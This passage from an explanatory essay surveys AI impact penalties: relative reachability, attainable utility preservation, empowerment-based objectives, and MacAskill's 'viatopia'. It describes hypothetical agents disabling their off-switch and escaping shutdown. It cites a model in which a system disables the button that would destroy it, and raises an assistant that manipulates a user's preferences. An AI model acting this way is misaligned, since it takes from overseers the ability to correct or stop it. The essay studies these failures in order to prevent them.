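The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, so an agent told to make an omelette will break eggs.

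If we ignore how long it takes to reach a state and assume that each action has only one possible result, the penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. It is zero exactly when the agent can still reach every state that was reachable from the baseline, which is set inclusion again. Gaining new states never offsets losing old ones, although it would under the counting rule.

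Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. On a scale from 0 for the short route to 1 for the longer one, agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. Agents with no penalty scored 0, and so did agents with a simpler penalty for being unable to return to the baseline state. The simpler penalty was equally high for both routes, because either way the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement.

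The choice of baseline also affects how agents behave. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it, since eating the sushi makes many states unreachable. Comparing with what would happen if the agent did nothing prevents this but can cause other problems. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so with this baseline it incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

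### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. Each auxiliary goal has its own reward function $R_i$. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the most reward of that kind the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does its best, with later rewards discounted. If $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

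$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

The agent then maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ times this penalty. The penalty is usually divided by the total the agent could attain on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, on which it could attain 10 and 6. If pushing a crate into a corner lowers the 10 to 7, the scaled penalty is 3/16. With $\lambda=0.67$, Turner and colleagues' default, the push subtracts about 0.13 from the agent's task reward.

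The penalty applies to gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as to losses. An agent that expects someone to switch it off could greatly improve its chances of achieving almost any goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested the method with randomly generated auxiliary goals in five small worlds. Depending on the world, an agent might trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back in danger, or stop a pallet from reaching someone. Agents that planned ahead with this penalty achieved the best outcome in all five worlds, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an agent with no penalty. Much of the advantage came from the choice of baseline and from penalising gains, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the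 same changes. In a version that learned by trial and error, as few as five random goals prevented side effects.

Random goals contain no information about what the designers want, so it is surprising that they work at all. Turner and colleagues explain that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting some of them protects others too. But the researchers also put only a few objects in each world, such as a crate or a vase, so a random goal could hardly concern anything else. A real room contains far more things that nobody cares about.

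### A broken vase and a lost grain of dust

Suppose a robot might break a vase or knock a grain of dust off a shelf into a crack, and can't undo either. While the grain is on the shelf, the robot could move it to any of ten spots. The table gives the relative reachability penalty for each accident, ignoring how long things take and the robot's own position. The last two rows replace full states with eleven goals, one for having the vase whole and one for having the grain on each of the ten spots.

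| What the penalty averages over | Weights | Broken vase | Lost grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the vase (2 states) | Equal | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vase, and whether the grain is on the shelf (4 states) | Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vase, and the grain's exact place (22 states) | Equal | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Vase, and the grain's exact place (22 states) | 99 for states with a whole vase, 1 for others | 0.99 | 0.91 |
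| Eleven goals | Equal | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Eleven goals | 99 for the vase, 1 for each spot | 0.91 | 0.09 |

In the first three rows, the description alone determines whether losing the grain is harmless, as bad as breaking the vase, or nearly twice as bad. Equal weights don't solve this problem of what counts as one option.

Weighting states by importance ranks the vase first in the fourth row, but the penalty for the grain stays high. Each state describes the vase and the grain together, so once the grain is in the crack, the robot can no longer reach ten of the eleven states with an unbroken vase. Weighting goals works better, because a goal can require an unbroken vase wherever the grain is. These weights serve the same purpose as attribute weights in a measure of variety, and again someone has to choose them.

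Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested weighting states, since people value being able to reach some much more than others. They thought an agent might learn the weights from human feedback. In the online discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna's greatest concern is that things nobody cares about, such as heat and the positions of air molecules, would dominate the penalty in the real world. Random auxiliary goals would then mostly reward particular arrangements of molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive air molecules would avoid this problem, but an agent with only human senses might not notice that it had filled a room with a poisonous gas that people can't see.

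On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that a penalty probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether this matters may depend on whether the water is special to someone, and we can tell only by knowing something about what people want. She thought preferences could enter through the description of states, the weights, or both.

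The same discussion quotes Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who thinks it is hard to design a penalty that is independent of human values, prevents every catastrophe and still lets the system do useful work.

Krakovna doesn't consider the dependence on values a serious defect if designing a penalty takes less information than teaching a system everything people want. One method needs no human input beyond the state of the world when the agent arrives. If people have lived in a room for years and the vase is still whole, they have probably taken care not to break it. But we can't infer the value of something from people's efforts if they had no power to protect it, so this method shares some of the weakness of relying on adaptive preferences.

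Random goals look more promising for detecting large changes in an agent's power. An agent that has been shut down can't pursue any goal, so escaping shutdown brings a large penalty under almost any list of goals. We may therefore need fewer judgments about value to prevent a system from taking control than to prevent it from damaging furniture.

### Whose options to protect

Later papers developed these penalties further. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks low impact above the agent's task but below deference to people, access to the off-switch and truthfulness. It measures impact with a version of attainable utility preservation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other ways of scoring actions. It also adjusts $\lambda$ during use, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This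 adjustment makes the degree of caution less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both original penalties protect the agent's own options. They help people only to the extent that people's options depend on the agent's. Other researchers have therefore tried to protect or increase human options directly, often by measuring empowerment, roughly how much a person's actions influence what happens later.

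In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a language model that helps people write programs. They trained it to continue a person's code only as far as another language model could easily predict, then stop so that the person could make the next decision. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The method doesn't require guessing what the programmer wants, but it assumes that unpredictable choices are the ones worth leaving to people. This assumption can fail, for example when a predictable line of code has serious consequences or when the unpredictable choice is only what to name a variable.

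Increasing one person's options can also reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes to increase a user's empowerment while a bystander pursued goals in the same space. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts. Designers of such a system must decide whose options to count as well as which options to count.

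Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, include everybody and give extra weight to those with the least power. They measure a person's power by how well she could attain each of many possible goals, without trying to find out which goals she has. If $C_g$ is her chance of attaining goal $g$, discounted for delay, her power in bits is

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

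They suggest $\zeta=2$. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain then has 1 bit of power. Someone who can attain any of four goals, each with only an even chance, has $\log_2(4\times0.25)=0$ bits, the same as someone who can attain only one goal for certain.

If people can attain $k$ goals with certainty, the formula gives $\log_2 k$, so it ranks them in the same order as the counting rule. Heitzig and Potham derive it from axioms, one of which makes power depend only on how attainable the goals are. Moving a grain of dust therefore counts as much as keeping a vase whole, if both are on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham want independent critics to examine the choice of goals and the level of detail in the system's model of the world, both of which could lead to "wishful thinking". They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, which would make the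 measure less like counting and more like Arrow's.

A system that maximises this kind of total may take away an option that people care about. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simple models, the system usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end the help the person needs to attain other goals. Someone who thinks people should always be able to get rid of an AI system would give that option much more weight than the formula does.

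A system can also affect what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends preserving a person's future options when the system is unsure of her preferences, but adds that designers must then model how the system influences her beliefs and preferences. Otherwise an assistant could leave every career open to Jill while persuading her that only one was worth considering.

### Postponing questions about value

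Some philosophers give similar advice to humanity as a whole. Companies are trying to build AI far more capable than any human, and in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, William MacAskill argues against choosing an ideal society to aim for now, because earlier generations were confident about their utopias and many of those look terrible to us. He also argues that solving only the most urgent problems one at a time isn't enough, because many huge problems will arrive at once and people will need a way to set priorities.

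MacAskill recommends aiming for an intermediate state, "viatopia", from which society could reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager with no career plans can still know that a good education will keep options open. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed one version of viatopia, a "long reflection", in which a society safe from catastrophe would take time to work out what the best future would be. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests, among other measures, slowing the rapid improvement of AI to delay events that might force civilisation onto one path.

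An instruction to keep options open has to specify which options, because nobody can keep all of them open. Preventing a nuclear war closes off the futures that would follow one, and a ban on settling other planets keeps them untouched but rules out the societies that might have lived there. We can't choose between such options just by counting possible futures, because the count would depend on how finely we described them, as it did for the grain of dust.

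MacAskill proposes looking for things that would help a society whatever future its people wanted. He models these "societal primary goods" on John Rawls's primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. His examples include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also favours conditions that help people reflect on their values and let better arguments win, and he calls the list provisional.

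This is a good answer when people with very different aims would benefit from the same thing, such as avoiding extinction. But the result depends on whose preferences are included, as it does with effective freedom. A community that wants to live without advanced technology may not see more of it as a benefit, so someone must decide whether its aims count. The goods can also conflict. MacAskill asks whether we should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and we can't determine how much delay to accept from a list of goods without weights.
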